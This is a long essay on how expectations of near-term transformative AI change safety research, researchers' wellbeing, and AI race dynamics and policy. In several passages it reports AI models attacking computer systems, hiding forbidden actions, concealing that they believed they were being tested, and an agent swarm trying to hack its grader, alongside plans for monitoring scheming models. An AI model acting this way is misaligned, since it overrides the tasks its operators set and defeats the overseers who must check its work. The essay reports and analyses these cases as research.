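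Spending is only a rough guide to readiness. In 2019 an international index ranked the United States first for pandemic preparedness and Britain second, and both then had high death rates. Stockpiles and plans that nobody uses between emergencies are easier to cut, and there is less reason to trust them. The RECOVERY trial's network worked well because hospitals used it for ordinary trials every year.

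For people who expect transformative AI soon, this cycle suggests asking for testing laboratories and trained inspectors during a period of alarm, when governments will pay for them. But governments tend to cut such funding once the alarm passes, and the work that helps in a crisis may have been done decades earlier. RECOVERY, for example, used a design borrowed from ISIS-2, which was then more than 30 years old. Anyone who expects AI to transform the world by 2028 therefore has to rely mostly on institutions that already exist.

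### Less data and a vaguer trigger

In 1976 the experts based their theories on three earlier pandemics, which Neustadt and Fineberg thought were too few to support them. By March 2020, researchers knew roughly how fast the coronavirus spread and how its danger rose with age, because thousands of people had already caught it. No society has yet experienced the arrival of transformative AI. Even METR's estimate of how much faster Anthropic's models are improving varies widely with the method of analysis. Progress may compound as infections do, but nobody knows how much harm follows from each doubling, so nobody can estimate the effect of a week's delay the way Knock and colleagues tried to.

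The trigger that Neustadt and Fineberg wanted is also harder to define for AI. A laboratory could confirm a second outbreak of swine flu within days, and newspapers would have reported it. Outsiders have no such way to confirm that Anthropic has met its threshold for AI-accelerated progress, because the company relied on its own forecast. A government that promised to act on such a threshold could spend months arguing about whether it had been met.

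In 1976, officials could have waited for a second swine flu outbreak, reasonably confident that they would recognise it. With AI, they may have to take small, reversible steps before any clear signal arrives, as Britain should have done in February 2020. Drastic measures are harder to time, because a false alarm could be as difficult to recognise as a real one. Doctors noticed the harm from the swine flu vaccine within ten weeks because they could count paralysed patients and compare them with unvaccinated people. If a rushed AI policy pushed two countries into a race, there would be no unaffected group to compare them with.

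## How have short timelines changed the work and judgement of safety researchers?

Several groups of AI safety researchers have changed direction since 2024, and most mention time in their explanations. These explanations are public, so we can ask whether each would still make sense if transformative AI were 20 years away. It is harder to tell whether the researchers' judgement has changed. There are some good measurements of hurried work in other sciences, but there is little evidence on stress, ethics and dissent among people who work on AI safety except what individuals say about themselves and their colleagues.

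### Methods that could be ready tomorrow

In *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security*, Shah, Irpan and colleagues (2025) explain how Google DeepMind plans to prevent advanced AI from doing severe harm. They are highly uncertain when powerful AI will arrive, but find it plausible that it will do so by 2030. They therefore want an "anytime" approach, one that the company could put in place quickly if it had to, so they concentrate on measures that fit easily into the way companies already build models, such as training a model to refuse harmful requests, monitoring what it does and restricting who can use it.

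Shah and colleagues chose measures that could be ready soon over approaches that might offer stronger theoretical guarantees, because they thought it unclear whether those approaches would be ready in time. This is more a hedge than a bet on short timelines, since a monitor that works in 2027 should still be of some use in 2035. But the choice would leave safety research worse off if advanced AI took until 2040 to arrive and nobody else had worked on the guarantees in the meantime.

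Some gaps in the plan have reasons other than haste. Shah and colleagues put off risks specific to superintelligence partly because they expect capabilities to rise without sudden jumps, which would let them test their methods along the way. They also leave out harms that arise when many people and AI systems interact, because preventing those often takes new norms or institutions that a single developer can't create.

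Marius Hobbhahn relied much more heavily on a date in *What's the short timeline plan?* (2025). He runs Apollo Research, which tests AI models for deception. He thought it plausible that by 2027 AI could replace a top researcher at a leading AI company. He imagined such a company offering to carry out any safety plan he gave it, as long as the delay was no more than three months. He felt that he had no good enough answer and that nobody else had published one. Models were becoming so capable, he wrote, that acting without a clear plan was irresponsible.

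Hobbhahn's plan deliberately made the pessimistic assumptions that safety techniques wouldn't improve much and that no company would agree to stop racing. It therefore aimed only to ensure that the first AI able to greatly speed up safety research wasn't secretly working against its developers and couldn't be stolen. That AI could then do a century's worth of safety research in under a year. The plan called for companies to keep models' written reasoning readable and honest, build much better monitors, and prepare for the possibility that a model is scheming anyway. Hobbhahn compared the plan to fitting a car with brakes before thinking about seat belts or airbags.

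He said that writing the plan helped him decide what mattered, and it also revealed neglected work. He thought nobody had tried very hard to make simple monitors reliable, although they would cost little to run. He also noticed that some security measures take years to develop, so a company expecting to need them in 2027 had to start before they felt necessary.

One commenter objected that Hobbhahn's plan left out everything that might draw in the American government. Another thought it had too much "doom mentality". Hobbhahn had written that leaving out any of his top-priority measures would very likely lead to catastrophe, but this second commenter thought readable reasoning and a monitor would probably be enough to catch the first such AI if it schemed. Hobbhahn conceded the point and said he had meant that leaving out any of them was riskier than he would accept.

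Hobbhahn called his post low-effort, said it had almost no theoretical grounding, and suggested a prize for a better plan. The group that published *AI 2027* has since released a more ambitious plan. According to Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing Plan A*, its central element is a joint regime for regulating AI, a kind of government action that Hobbhahn's plan did not rely on.

### From research to persuasion

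The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), one of the oldest organisations in AI safety, spent most of its history on technical research into alignment, the problem of making an AI system pursue the goals its developers intend. In January 2024, MIRI (2024) announced that alignment research was very unlikely to progress quickly enough to prevent human extinction. MIRI made public communication and policy its top priority. MIRI's *April 2024 Newsletter* (2024) adds that the organisation had grown relatively more hopeful about an agreement between governments to halt the most advanced AI development for a very long time.

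This argument compares how fast AI is improving with how fast alignment research is progressing, so it doesn't depend on a particular date. Somebody who thought alignment would take 50 years would reach the same conclusion with a forecast of 2045. Another reason MIRI had was that the release of ChatGPT had made many more people willing to discuss extinction, which would have made it a good time to start talking to the public on almost any timeline.

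MIRI gained a communications team and a group working on the technical side of AI governance. It also did some work in Washington, though its charitable status limited how much. The best-known result of the new direction is *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, a 2025 bestseller by Eliezer Yudkowsky, who co-founded MIRI, and Nate Soares, its president. In exchange, MIRI did much less alignment research. The change also took time. A member of MIRI's communications team wrote that it was a large part of why the organisation had looked quieter in 2024 than the year before. That delay would be a serious loss for an organisation that expected AI within three years.

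MIRI gave up little by leaving alignment research if it was right about the research's prospects. Otherwise, the field lost much of the effort of one of its most experienced teams. A more accurate AI timeline would do little to show whether MIRI was right, because the disagreement is mainly about how hard alignment is.

### Giving up on a full explanation

Interpretability is the study of what happens inside an AI model as it produces an answer. Anthropic's interpretability team long aimed to explain this completely, by breaking a model down into understandable parts and describing how they work together. In *Interpretability team priorities update*, Lindsey (2026) says that over the past year the team has moved towards research likely to help with safety immediately or within 6 to 18 months.

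Most of the reasons he gives concern AI models that already exist. They have attacked real computer systems and tried to cover up forbidden actions, and investigators want to know what a model was "thinking" when it did so. Reading a model's written reasoning is also becoming less useful for catching problems. Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without writing out the steps, and OpenAI has reported that the reasoning of its GPT-6 Astra is harder to monitor than that of an earlier model. Readable reasoning had topped Hobbhahn's list less than two years earlier. The old goal had also proved difficult to reach.

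An 18-month horizon suits someone with short timelines, but these would be good reasons for the change even if transformative AI were decades away. Google DeepMind's interpretability team had made a similar change a year earlier. The team's *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* explains that models had become more capable, that progress towards a complete explanation had been disappointing, and that most existing tools struggled with the behaviour that now mattered. None of these reasons is about when transformative AI will arrive. Short timelines can also be a reason to do more interpretability. In 2025, Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, called for a greater effort to understand AI models before they became overwhelmingly powerful, and set the company a goal of reliably detecting most model problems by 2027.

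The new direction has produced some useful tools. In *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026) trained one AI model to describe another's internal activity in words and a second to reconstruct the activity from the description. If the reconstruction is close, the description must have captured real information about the activity. Before Anthropic released Claude Opus 4.6, this method revealed cases in which the model believed it was being tested but didn't say so. Anthropic now runs monitors based on such tools, though Lindsey's team doesn't consider them reliable enough to be the main defence.

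The two teams may have underestimated the value of the work they cut back. In *Neural Networks Are Already Clean*, Cammarata argues that researchers misread early evidence as showing that individual neurons respond to a hopelessly mixed set of unrelated concepts. Almost no neurons in the last layer of a well-known older image model made sense to the people who first studied it. After ordinary improvements to the model's design, 99–100% of them did. Cammarata, who works at the interpretability company Goodfire, calls this a working hypothesis, and knowing what a neuron responds to is still far from knowing why a model lied. But if he is right, both teams cut back just as their original goal was becoming achievable. Researchers who expected AI in 20 years could spend two of them finding out whether he is right, but those who expect it in two years have to choose what to work on before they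 know.

### Does hurried research get worse?

Nobody seems to have compared the quality of AI safety papers with how soon their authors expected AI. COVID-19 papers were worse than others, but novelty could explain some of the difference. A cleaner comparison comes from structural biology, where scientists work out the three-dimensional shapes of proteins.

*Race to the Bottom* (Hill and Stein, 2025) studies a trade-off that many researchers face. Scientists do a project better if they work on it for longer, but another team may publish first. The most promising projects attract the most rivals, so Hill and Stein predict that scientists will rush those the most and do them worst. They test this on protein structures because a public database scores every structure on objective measures, such as how fine a detail the experiment could detect. They estimated each protein's potential from what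 scientists knew about it before starting, including how many papers others had already written about it, and compared proteins with potential near the top of the range with those near the bottom.

Among 16,215 structures from ordinary university and industry scientists, high-potential proteins were over 60% more likely to be the subject of a race. Scientists also finished these structures sooner and at lower quality. Because high-potential proteins might simply be harder to work out, Hill and Stein also looked at 4,219 structures from publicly funded groups whose job was to map as many proteins as possible. These groups had less reason to race, since they published only 19% of their structures in a paper, against 83% for the others.

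| High-potential proteins compared with low-potential ones | Ordinary scientists | Ordinary scientists, after subtracting the same difference in the mapping groups |
|---|---|---|
| Time to finish | About 2.5 months shorter | Over 4 months shorter |
| Quality, in standard deviations | 0.7 lower | 0.4 lower |

The 0.4 is probably a low estimate, because the mapping groups may also have raced a little. The same lead scientist did worse work on high-potential proteins than on their other projects, so careless people choosing exciting topics doesn't fully explain the difference. In a separate survey experiment covering several fields, researchers who believed a project was very competitive worked faster and made fewer quality checks.

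Cutting short the work on the structure seems to have hurt quality, but working fast was not in itself the problem. At every level of potential, the mapping groups finished sooner than everyone else, by more than a year on average, and their structures were at least as good. They saved much of that time by not writing papers.

Other scientists later repaired most of the damage by solving the same proteins again, but this was wasteful. Repeating a typical structure costs about $120,000, and Hill and Stein estimate the total since 1971 at $2.3 billion to $6.6 billion. If transformative AI is three years away, researchers may never redo a flawed safety result. They are also less likely to notice the flaw, because alignment research has nothing like the database's scores.

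However, when biologists lose a race, they lose the credit but the world still gets the result. If safety researchers finish too late, the world may get nothing from their work. They therefore have a better reason to hurry than the biologists did, but less justification for skipping checks.

In research described in 2002, Teresa Amabile and colleagues studied creativity under time pressure in ordinary jobs. At the end of each working day, 177 employees on 22 project teams at seven American companies rated the day's time pressure from one to seven and described something that had happened. The researchers looked for signs of creative thinking in more than 9,000 of these diary entries. People were 45% less likely to think creatively on days with the maximum rating than on other days, and the effect lingered into the following days. However, they tended to feel more creative when they were under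 pressure.

People did sometimes think creatively on very pressured days, if they could concentrate on one task and believed the urgency was real. Such days were rare, because most pressured days were full of meetings and interruptions. A safety researcher who is convinced that AI is coming soon has that sense of urgency but may not have the uninterrupted hours. The diaries can't prove that pressure reduced creativity, since a day when everything goes wrong is both stressful and a poor one for new ideas. Hurried people may also have written shorter entries, which would leave fewer signs of creativity to find.

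### Two tests for an emergency

Anna Salamon, co-founder of the Center for Applied Rationality, which runs workshops on clear thinking, had met people who put parts of their lives on hold because they saw AI as an emergency. In *What should you change in response to an "emergency"?* (2022), she proposed two tests for whether doing so makes sense.

The first is how long the emergency will last. In an emergency, people can borrow from their future by skipping sleep, running up debts or asking friends for favours. Staying up all night may make sense for someone who has five hours to solve a problem, but someone who has a year should sleep normally. Good evidence for this comes from outside AI safety. In 2003, Hans Van Dongen and colleagues limited healthy adults to six hours in bed each night. After two weeks, the adults performed about as badly on some tests as people who had stayed awake for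 a whole night, and they were largely unaware of it. The economist John Pencavel reanalysed records of British munitions workers in the First World War and found that people working 70 hours a week produced little more than people working 56. Since two weeks of short sleep was enough to impair people, even a two-year AI timeline should be treated as a long emergency.

Salamon's other test is how well you know what to do. Someone who will lose their home unless they pay the mortgage may be right to take extra shifts at a mind-numbing job, because they know what the money is for. If nobody knows what would solve the problem, it is better to protect things that help with almost anything, such as curiosity, health and friendships, even when time is short.

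Suppose a company will release a model in two weeks, and one person on its safety team has 150 known checks left to do, each of which takes an hour. They would finish 100 of the checks by working 50 hours a week and all of them by working 80. Long hours are the better choice by both tests in this case, but the tests can give different answers in others.

Now suppose the team has no list. It suspects that the model behaves differently when nobody is watching, but doesn't know how to check. The emergency is just as short, so under the first test the team should still work long hours, but under the second it should go home at six. Say that on a normal day the team has a 10% chance of a useful idea, a figure I have made up, and that exhaustion lowers this by 45%, as on the worst days in Amabile's diaries. Over 14 days, the chance of at least one useful idea falls from 77% to 55%. The 45% drop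 was measured over whole days, so it already accounts for any extra hours people worked. The second test gives the better answer here, provided that pressure caused the drop in creativity.

Salamon relied mostly on the second test herself. She thought that the most dangerous period might be a couple of years away or more than 30, and that nobody had a good understanding of how to make AI safe. Someone who disagreed with her about the date could therefore still take her advice. Researchers have come to understand parts of the problem better since 2022. An engineer building the monitors on Hobbhahn's list knows fairly well what to do and could justify a few weeks of intense work before a release, but a researcher looking for a new theory of alignment probably couldn't.

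### Living in alarm

Salamon also thought she saw more burnout than could be useful. Some people were exhausting themselves in machine-learning internships that had little to do with any plan for making AI safe, and several had told her that this kind of work had made them lose their serious hobbies or interests. She was describing people she knew, who may not be typical.

Holly Elmore, who runs the campaign group PauseAI US, makes a similar complaint about activists. She says those who constantly feel urgency move from one quick, minor project to another instead of sticking to a plan. They get frustrated with protests, which start small and take a lot of cooperation, and hope that a single video will change everyone's mind. She suspects that many tell themselves they only need to keep going for three years, by which time they will have won or died. Some, she says, are so burnt out that they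 can see an upside to dying. Elmore wants people to prepare for a long campaign and live good lives while they work on it. When someone asked whether this meant giving up on the shortest timelines, she asked whether people focused on them were doing real work or just panicking.

That is a fair question to ask of a particular person, but it isn't an argument against urgent work in general. Hobbhahn took a 2027 timeline seriously and produced a list of tasks. Elmore's strategy takes three to six years, though she expects some benefits sooner. Forecasters now give a substantial chance that AI will overtake the best human experts before the strategy is complete. She also has to keep a campaign going, which depends on people staying.

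Sarah, who writes the newsletter Longer Ramblings, recommends working as though AI will arrive soon, but not living that way. She describes the temptation to pity students and commuters who don't know what is coming, and warns that people who think they have little time can spend money rashly or overlook opportunities that take years to produce results. But she says thinking about short timelines has also shaken her out of some malaises and made her appreciate the world more.

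Urgency can therefore do some good. People may feel free to drop a dull project, end a pointless weekly meeting or write the paper they have been avoiding. Salamon compares this to the way a brush with death sometimes reminds people what they care about. She distinguishes useful wake-up calls from harmful ones by their effect on a person's long-term abilities. Urgency has probably helped someone who has started exercising, seeing friends and attempting riskier research, but not someone who lives on stimulants and says they have no time to read a textbook.

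These personal accounts all come from people who write essays about their feelings. People who cope well have less reason to write one, and the most burnt-out may have left the field. No published survey appears to have compared stress, burnout or career choices among AI safety workers with their AI timelines. A single survey couldn't show whether short timelines caused any differences, since anxious people may be drawn to short timelines to begin with. Questioning the same people every few months would be more informative, because it could show whether their health and plans changed when their forecasts did. Forecasts swung sharply during 2026, so it would have been a good year to start.

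### When everything seems to be at stake

A person in a hurry may behave worse without deciding to. In a 1973 experiment, John Darley and Daniel Batson sent 40 trainee priests and ministers to give a talk in another building. On the way, each passed a man slumped and coughing in a doorway. Of those who had time to spare, 63% offered help, compared with 10% of those who thought they were late. The groups were small, but the difference was large. The evidence that hurry makes people dishonest is weaker. In 2012, Shaul Shalvi and colleagues reported that people lied more about the roll of a die when they had only seconds to answer, but two larger replications didn't find the effect.

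AI safety researchers rarely have to make decisions in seconds. A greater risk to their judgement is the argument that if everyone will die in two years, no rule is worth keeping. Yudkowsky, who is more pessimistic about AI than almost anyone, rejected this argument in *MIRI announces new "Death With Dignity" strategy*, published on 1 April 2022. The date left readers wondering how much of it was a joke. He thought that humanity would almost certainly not survive advanced AI, but that people should still do whatever honestly improves the odds.

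Yudkowsky warned against pursuing a desperate scheme that probably won't work as if it will, on the grounds that otherwise all is lost. Soon the scheme needs another convenient assumption, and then another. If three such assumptions each have a 20% chance of being true and are independent, the scheme makes sense in fewer than one case in a hundred. In the others, it wastes effort or does harm. He applied the same reasoning to terrible acts, saying that he would break his ethical rules only if doing so would really save the world, and that in real life it wouldn't.

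This is a claim about facts, so it won't persuade somebody who is sure they have found the exception. The better protection is to distrust that certainty, especially after a frightening week. Yudkowsky also measured success by the odds of survival, which gives people less reason to gamble. On that scale, raising the chance of survival from 1% to 2% is worth about as much as raising it from 50% to 67%, so modest and honest work is very valuable even when the situation looks hopeless.

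His argument was more about hopelessness than time, but a short timeline does add a temptation to be dishonest. People keep promises partly because others will trust them later, which may seem not to matter if little time is left. Suppose that a campaigner could exaggerate some test results, which would do 3 units of good now but 1 unit of harm, through lost trust, every year until AI arrives. The net effect would be 1 unit of good if AI arrives in two years and 7 units of harm if it takes ten. With only those two possibilities, exaggerating does more good than harm on average only if the chance of the early date is above 87.5%. The numbers are invented, but they illustrate how sure of a short timeline the campaigner would have to be. The example also leaves out the possibility that trust matters most at the end, when companies and governments must decide quickly whose warnings to believe.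 Salamon put accurate trust in one another's words first among the resources she wanted people to have as AI approached.

There seems to be no systematic evidence on whether people with short timelines actually lie, leak or break laws more often than their colleagues.

### Disagreeing in a hurry

In research that Arie Kruglanski and Donna Webster published in 1991, groups of Israeli scouts were choosing where to hold their annual work camp, and one member argued for an unpopular site. The others thought worse of that member when the objection came close to the deadline than when it came early in the discussion. This is understandable, since a late objection is more disruptive, but a group that believes it is always close to a deadline could come to react this way to every objection.

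Elmore says allies tell her that she doesn't take the danger seriously because she has a plan that lasts several years. She thinks they mistake panic for seriousness. If she is right, showing alarm has become a way to prove loyalty, and someone with a sensible doubt about timelines may keep it to themselves. One reader of Salamon's essay said emergencies also have a subtler appeal, because every move seems forced and there is no awkwardness or need to weigh one thing against another. The same reader became more sceptical of claims of emergency after noticing that anyone who can convince others of one gains a great deal of their attention and effort.

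Urgency can also be a reason to invite criticism. Hobbhahn argued that AI companies should publish detailed safety plans because timelines were short, so that governments, academics and the public could find the faults in time to fix them. Commenters on his post found two faults in it.

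## How does the belief change what AI companies and governments do?

People who agreed that artificial general intelligence (AGI, roughly AI that matches people at most mental work) might be close have wanted the government to do nearly opposite things. In September 2024, Senator Richard Blumenthal told a hearing on AI oversight that AGI could be one to three years away. He had already proposed requiring companies to get a licence before developing the most powerful models. The same year, the US-China Economic and Security Review Commission, which advises Congress, argued for an effort on the scale of the Manhattan Project to make sure America built AGI first. Vandenbroeck mentions Blumenthal's forecast and the commission's proposal as signs of how seriously Washington had begun to take the idea of AGI.

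A short timeline makes action urgent, but companies and governments still have to judge whether the greater danger is an AI that nobody controls or one that a rival controls. They also have to judge whether one side can slow down without giving another the lead. Two groups of researchers have built formal models of the second question.

### Teams that cut corners to win

*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) models n teams competing to build the first powerful AI. Each team has a capability, c, drawn at random between 0 and µ, and chooses a level of safety, s, between 0 and 1. The team with the highest c − s wins, so lowering s improves a team's chance of winning. The winner's AI works with probability s and otherwise causes a disaster. A team gets 1 if its own AI works, 0 if there is a disaster, and 1 − e if a rival's AI works, where e measures enmity between teams.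 At e = 1, a team dislikes a rival's success as much as a disaster.

The teams settle where none can gain by changing its safety level alone. How careful the winner is then depends on what the teams know:

nobody knows any team's capability: s = µ / (en)

each team knows only its own capability, x: s = x / (en − e + 1)

everybody knows every team's capability: s = (the leader's lead over the next team) / e

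In each case s can't go above 1. With µ set to 1, the formulas give these chances of disaster:

| | No capabilities known | Own capability known | All capabilities known |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two teams, e = 1 | 50% | 67% | 67% |
| Two teams, e = 0.5 | 0% | 56% | 42% |
| Five teams, e = 1 | 80% | 83% | 83% |

In Armstrong and colleagues' 2013 model of an AI race, less enmity between teams makes the race safer, and having fewer teams usually does too. Surprisingly, the race becomes more dangerous when teams know their own and each other's capabilities. A team that knows it is weak can compete only by taking more risk, and a leader that sees a rival close behind has to drop precautions to stay in front. Armstrong and colleagues thought that real research groups were close to total ignorance, because nobody knew how hard AI would be to build. A company that measures how much its own models speed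 up its research is no longer so ignorant. Anthropic withheld part of METR's evidence because it might help rivals go faster. According to the model, rivals might also become less careful if they learned how close the race was. But secrecy makes it harder for teams to build the trust they need to agree on slowing down.

This model doesn't include time, so a short timeline can affect its results only through the variables it does include. Someone who expects AI in two years may expect only a few teams to compete, which lowers the risk. They may also think that the winner will dominate everyone else, which raises enmity, and that skipping a month of tests could decide the race, which amounts to a lower µ. The model can't show which effect would be largest.

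### Short races and long ones

*To regulate or not* (Han, Pereira and colleagues, 2019) added the length of the race. Two developers each have to complete W steps. A careful developer takes one step per round and pays a safety cost, c. A careless one skips this cost and takes s steps per round (s now stands for speed). In every round they share income b from the AI products they already sell, in proportion to their speed. Whoever finishes first takes a prize, B, or half of it in a tie. With probability p_r, the careless developer suffers a disaster and loses everything. In each round it may also be caught, in which case it earns nothing from sales in that round.

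This example uses values from Han and colleagues: a prize of 10,000, income of 4 per round, a safety cost of 1 per round, and a careless developer that moves 1.5 times as fast as a careful one, with a 50% chance of getting caught and a 60% chance of disaster. In a race of 100 steps, two careful developers each get 51 per round: 50 from half the prize, and 1 from half the income minus the safety cost. A careless developer facing a careful one wins the whole prize in 67 rounds, or 150 per round, and earns another 1.2 per round from sales. Because of the risk of disaster, it keeps this total 40% of the time, so its payoff is 60.5 per round on average. The table gives the other cases, and the same race with 10,000 steps.

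| Average payoff per round | 100 steps | 10,000 steps |
|---|---|---|
| Careful, against a careful rival | 51 | 1.5 |
| Careless, against a careful rival | 60.5 | 1.1 |
| Careful, against a careless rival | 1.8 | 1.8 |
| Careless, against a careless rival | 30.6 | 0.9 |

Each developer does better by being careless in the short race, whatever its rival does, although both would be better off if both were careful. The prize in the long race is too far away to matter much, so each developer does better by being careful, again whatever its rival does. With these numbers, the better choice changes from carelessness to care when the race is between about 1,900 and 2,500 steps long.

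In a race so short that only the prize matters, developers do better if all are careful than if all are careless when p_r is above 1 − 1/s, which is 33% here. But Han and colleagues assume that developers copy whoever is doing well, so careful behaviour takes over only when p_r is above 1 − 1/(3s), or 78%. (The 3 is there because a careless developer wins a whole prize against a careful rival and half a prize against a careless one, which add up to three times the half prize a careful developer can win.) Between 33% and 78%, rules that enforce care make everyone in the race better off. With five developers instead of two, the upper figure rises to 94%, because one careless team is enough to beat the rest.

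Below 33%, Han and colleagues conclude that safety rules would do more harm than good, and that in some long races they would even encourage risk-taking. I wouldn't apply that advice to transformative AI, because the model measures welfare as the developers' average payoff and leaves out harm to the public. Even in the version where a disaster spreads, it affects only the other competitors.

The model also assumes that everyone knows how long the race is, and mistaken beliefs would change the results. If the race has 10,000 steps and both developers think it has 100, both cut corners and earn 0.9 per round instead of 1.5. A shared false belief in long timelines would benefit them, since two developers who think a 100-step race has 10,000 steps both stay careful and earn 51 instead of 30.6. But a developer that made this mistake alone would earn 1.8 while its rival earned 60.5, so each has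 a reason to keep checking whether the other still believes the race is long.

How tempted a developer is to cut corners in the short race also depends on whether payoffs are counted per round or over the whole race. Counting per round favors finishing early, as if the developer could then start another race. Over the whole race, a developer facing a careful rival can expect 4,032 if it is careless and 5,100 if it is careful. The total seems the better measure if the prize can be won only once. In that case, each developer would prefer to stay careful as long as it trusted the other to do the same. They would cut corners because of distrust, and the short timeline would matter mainly by leaving them less time to overcome it.

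Han and colleagues list other omissions. Accidents caused by carelessness might lengthen the race, and AGI may require the results of several races. They also say that talking about the race, and about how close AGI is, could change the course of the race.

### What people conclude from a short timeline

In a 2018 paper, Stephen Cave and Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, then both at Cambridge, described three dangers connected with an AI race. The first is that talking about a race can do harm even if nobody is racing, because it makes rivals feel insecure and makes it harder for them to discuss safety. The second is that competitors in an actual race may neglect precautions or come into conflict. The third is that the winner may hold too much power. Cave and Ó hÉigeartaigh advised describing AI as something countries could develop together for shared benefits.

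Staying silent about short timelines also has a downside. Mark Beall, a former Pentagon official, says in *DoD & AGI Preparedness* that people worried about AGI long avoided raising it in Washington because they feared speeding up the risks that worried them. He thinks that is why many officials either haven't heard that AGI could come soon or don't take the possibility seriously. A warning that gives a near date but doesn't mention a rival might inform officials without speeding up those risks, though listeners may still think of a rival themselves.

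In *Situational Awareness*, a 2024 essay, former OpenAI researcher Leopold Aschenbrenner called AGI by 2027 strikingly plausible and predicted that the American government would be running its own AGI project by 2027 or 2028. He argued that AI that could do AI research would soon lead to superintelligence, which would give whoever had it an overwhelming military advantage. He thought the state would have to step in because start-ups could not protect such a technology from Chinese spies. He wanted a large lead partly for safety, because a country one or two years ahead could spend some of that time making its AI safe, which a two-month lead would not allow.

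The first model gives this some support. Suppose a national project turns a race between five mildly hostile teams (e = 0.5) into one between two bitter enemies (e = 1), with µ still at 1. The chance of disaster falls from 60% to 50% if nobody knows anyone's capability, and stays at about 67% if everybody knows everyone's. Having fewer teams roughly offsets the greater hostility. But the arrival date is fixed in the model, and an American project on that scale could persuade China to start its own, which might shrink the lead that was supposed to allow time for caution.

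Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, was less sure what to conclude. In March, Clark (2025) wrote in *Import AI 405* that powerful AI would probably arrive during the current presidential term, perhaps by the end of 2026 or in 2027. Until then he had asked only for "no regret" measures, which help on any timeline, including outside organisations able to test AI models, better government monitoring of AI's effects on the economy, investment in chip factories and electricity, and stronger security at the leading AI companies. He thought these would almost certainly not be enough if powerful AI came that soon.

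Clark considered stronger measures that people might regret if short timelines proved wrong. Companies could adopt security so strict that it made working there miserable, governments could require outside testing before any release, and people like him could publicise or even demonstrate particular misuses of AI. Strict security and compulsory testing would slow useful progress and might provoke a backlash. Demonstrations could give criminals ideas, or lead the public to ignore later warnings if the danger didn't appear. Clark didn't say which measures he would choose.

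His "no regret" list suits only some goals, though. More chips and power stations are useful on any timeline to someone who wants America to build AI first, but someone who thinks AI is already moving too fast would see them as harmful on any timeline. The label obscures this disagreement over whether faster AI development is good, which would remain even if both people agreed on the dates.

The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor reject drastic measures more firmly. *AI as Normal Technology* (2025) argues that AI will change the economy over decades, as electricity did, because people and organisations adopt new methods slowly. Narayanan and Kapoor also think that estimates of the chance of catastrophe are too weakly supported to guide policy. They prefer resilience, which means improving society's ability to withstand and recover from harm from any source, for example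 through better computer security, accident reporting and technical expertise in government. They think restricting powerful AI to a few trusted companies would make society more fragile, because everything would then depend on those companies.

Their case is strongest against measures that concentrate power, such as Aschenbrenner's national project. It is weaker against a testing law, which barely changes the number of developers. Resilience also takes years to build, so it suits the slow change they expect better than fast change. Whether resilience is enough depends mainly on whether society could recover from the first serious failure. If it could, resilience is sensible even for someone who expects transformative AI in 2028, but if it might not, resilience won't be enough even if transformative AI arrives in 2045.

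### Export controls and the long run

On 7 October 2022, the American government restricted sales to China of the most advanced AI chips and the equipment for making them, neither of which China could match at the time. The case for such controls depends heavily on when AI arrives, because their benefits come first. They slow Chinese developers at once, but they also give China more reason to build a chip industry good enough to make the controls useless, which would take many years. Ord raised this long-run drawback in his essay for Forethought.

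Suppose, with invented figures, that the controls do 3 units of good if transformative AI arrives before China catches up in chips, and 2 units of harm if it arrives afterwards. The controls are then worthwhile if the chance of the earlier arrival is above 40%. An official who put that chance at 20% would need some other reason to support them.

The government gave other reasons when it announced the controls, saying that China was using advanced chips for surveillance and for weapons, including nuclear ones. Three weeks earlier, Jake Sullivan, the national security adviser, had said that America should keep as large a lead as possible in certain technologies. The controls also came before OpenAI released ChatGPT at the end of November, when few people in government were discussing AGI in public. And the government had been restricting technology sales to Chinese companies such as Huawei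 since 2019. This suggests that it would have imposed some controls whatever officials believed about AI timelines.

If Ord is right that the White House was focused on shorter timelines, the belief may still have determined how far the controls went and how much officials worried about the 2030s. Ben Buchanan, who advised President Biden on AI, said in March 2025 that systems fitting the description of AGI would quite likely arrive during Donald Trump's presidency. But he said this more than two years after the decision, and the evidence had changed a great deal by then. Only records from 2022 could show what dates officials had in mind when they made the decision.

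In January 2025, Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, published an essay arguing for stronger controls on chip exports to China. He wrote that AI smarter than almost all humans at almost everything would most likely arrive in 2026 or 2027, a forecast that Forethought quotes as an example of very short timelines. On that schedule, China would not have time to build its own supply of chips. Amodei had commercial reasons to want Chinese competitors held back, but his argument is sound if the forecast is correct.

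Later that year, Trump's government instead allowed the chip designer Nvidia to resume some sales to China in return for a share of the revenue. Officials argued that this would keep Chinese developers dependent on American technology. They were in effect giving more weight to the long-run harm Ord describes. But they had just as strong a motive to please a large exporter and collect the money, so the sales are poor evidence that they expected AI to arrive late.

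### Anthropic slows down

Amodei had a very short timeline in January 2025 but kept building AI. He began to call for a slowdown only 20 months later, in September 2026, in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, 2026). He gave two reasons for changing his mind. The first was that AI had been advancing drastically faster since about the summer, mainly because AI was helping to build the next models. The second was an incident at OpenAI in which a swarm of AI agents attacked computer systems unrelated to their task and tried to hack the program that was grading them. He feared that in 6–12 months a more capable swarm could take over the entire internet.

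He also said he had thought a pause made little sense in 2023 because the models were too weak to deceive anyone or act on their own, so nobody would have known what to do with the time. He compared studying those models to learn about alignment to experimenting on bacteria to learn about human psychology. He thought the newer models were worth studying, and that even an extra year or two could greatly reduce the risk.

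At the end of November, Amodei announced that Anthropic was delaying pretraining, the longest stage of training, for its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January. He said the company wanted better alignment and better security for the model's weights (the numbers that make up a trained model, which a thief could copy). He also said that no incident had prompted the delay and that American companies are rarely more than a few months apart (StanislavKrym, 2026, *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks*). As an experiment, Anthropic will also wait 14 days after training any model that advances the frontier before using it to improve later models' capabilities (Lotz, 2026, *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay*). Amodei wants a law requiring longer waits, starting at perhaps 60–90 days.

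In *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"* (Lifland, 2026), the AI Futures Project, which published *AI 2027*, estimates how much time these measures would gain.

| Measure | Median delay to full automation of AI research | Median delay to automation of nearly all white-collar work |
|---|---|---|
| 14-day wait, kept up throughout the acceleration | About 2 weeks | About 4 weeks |
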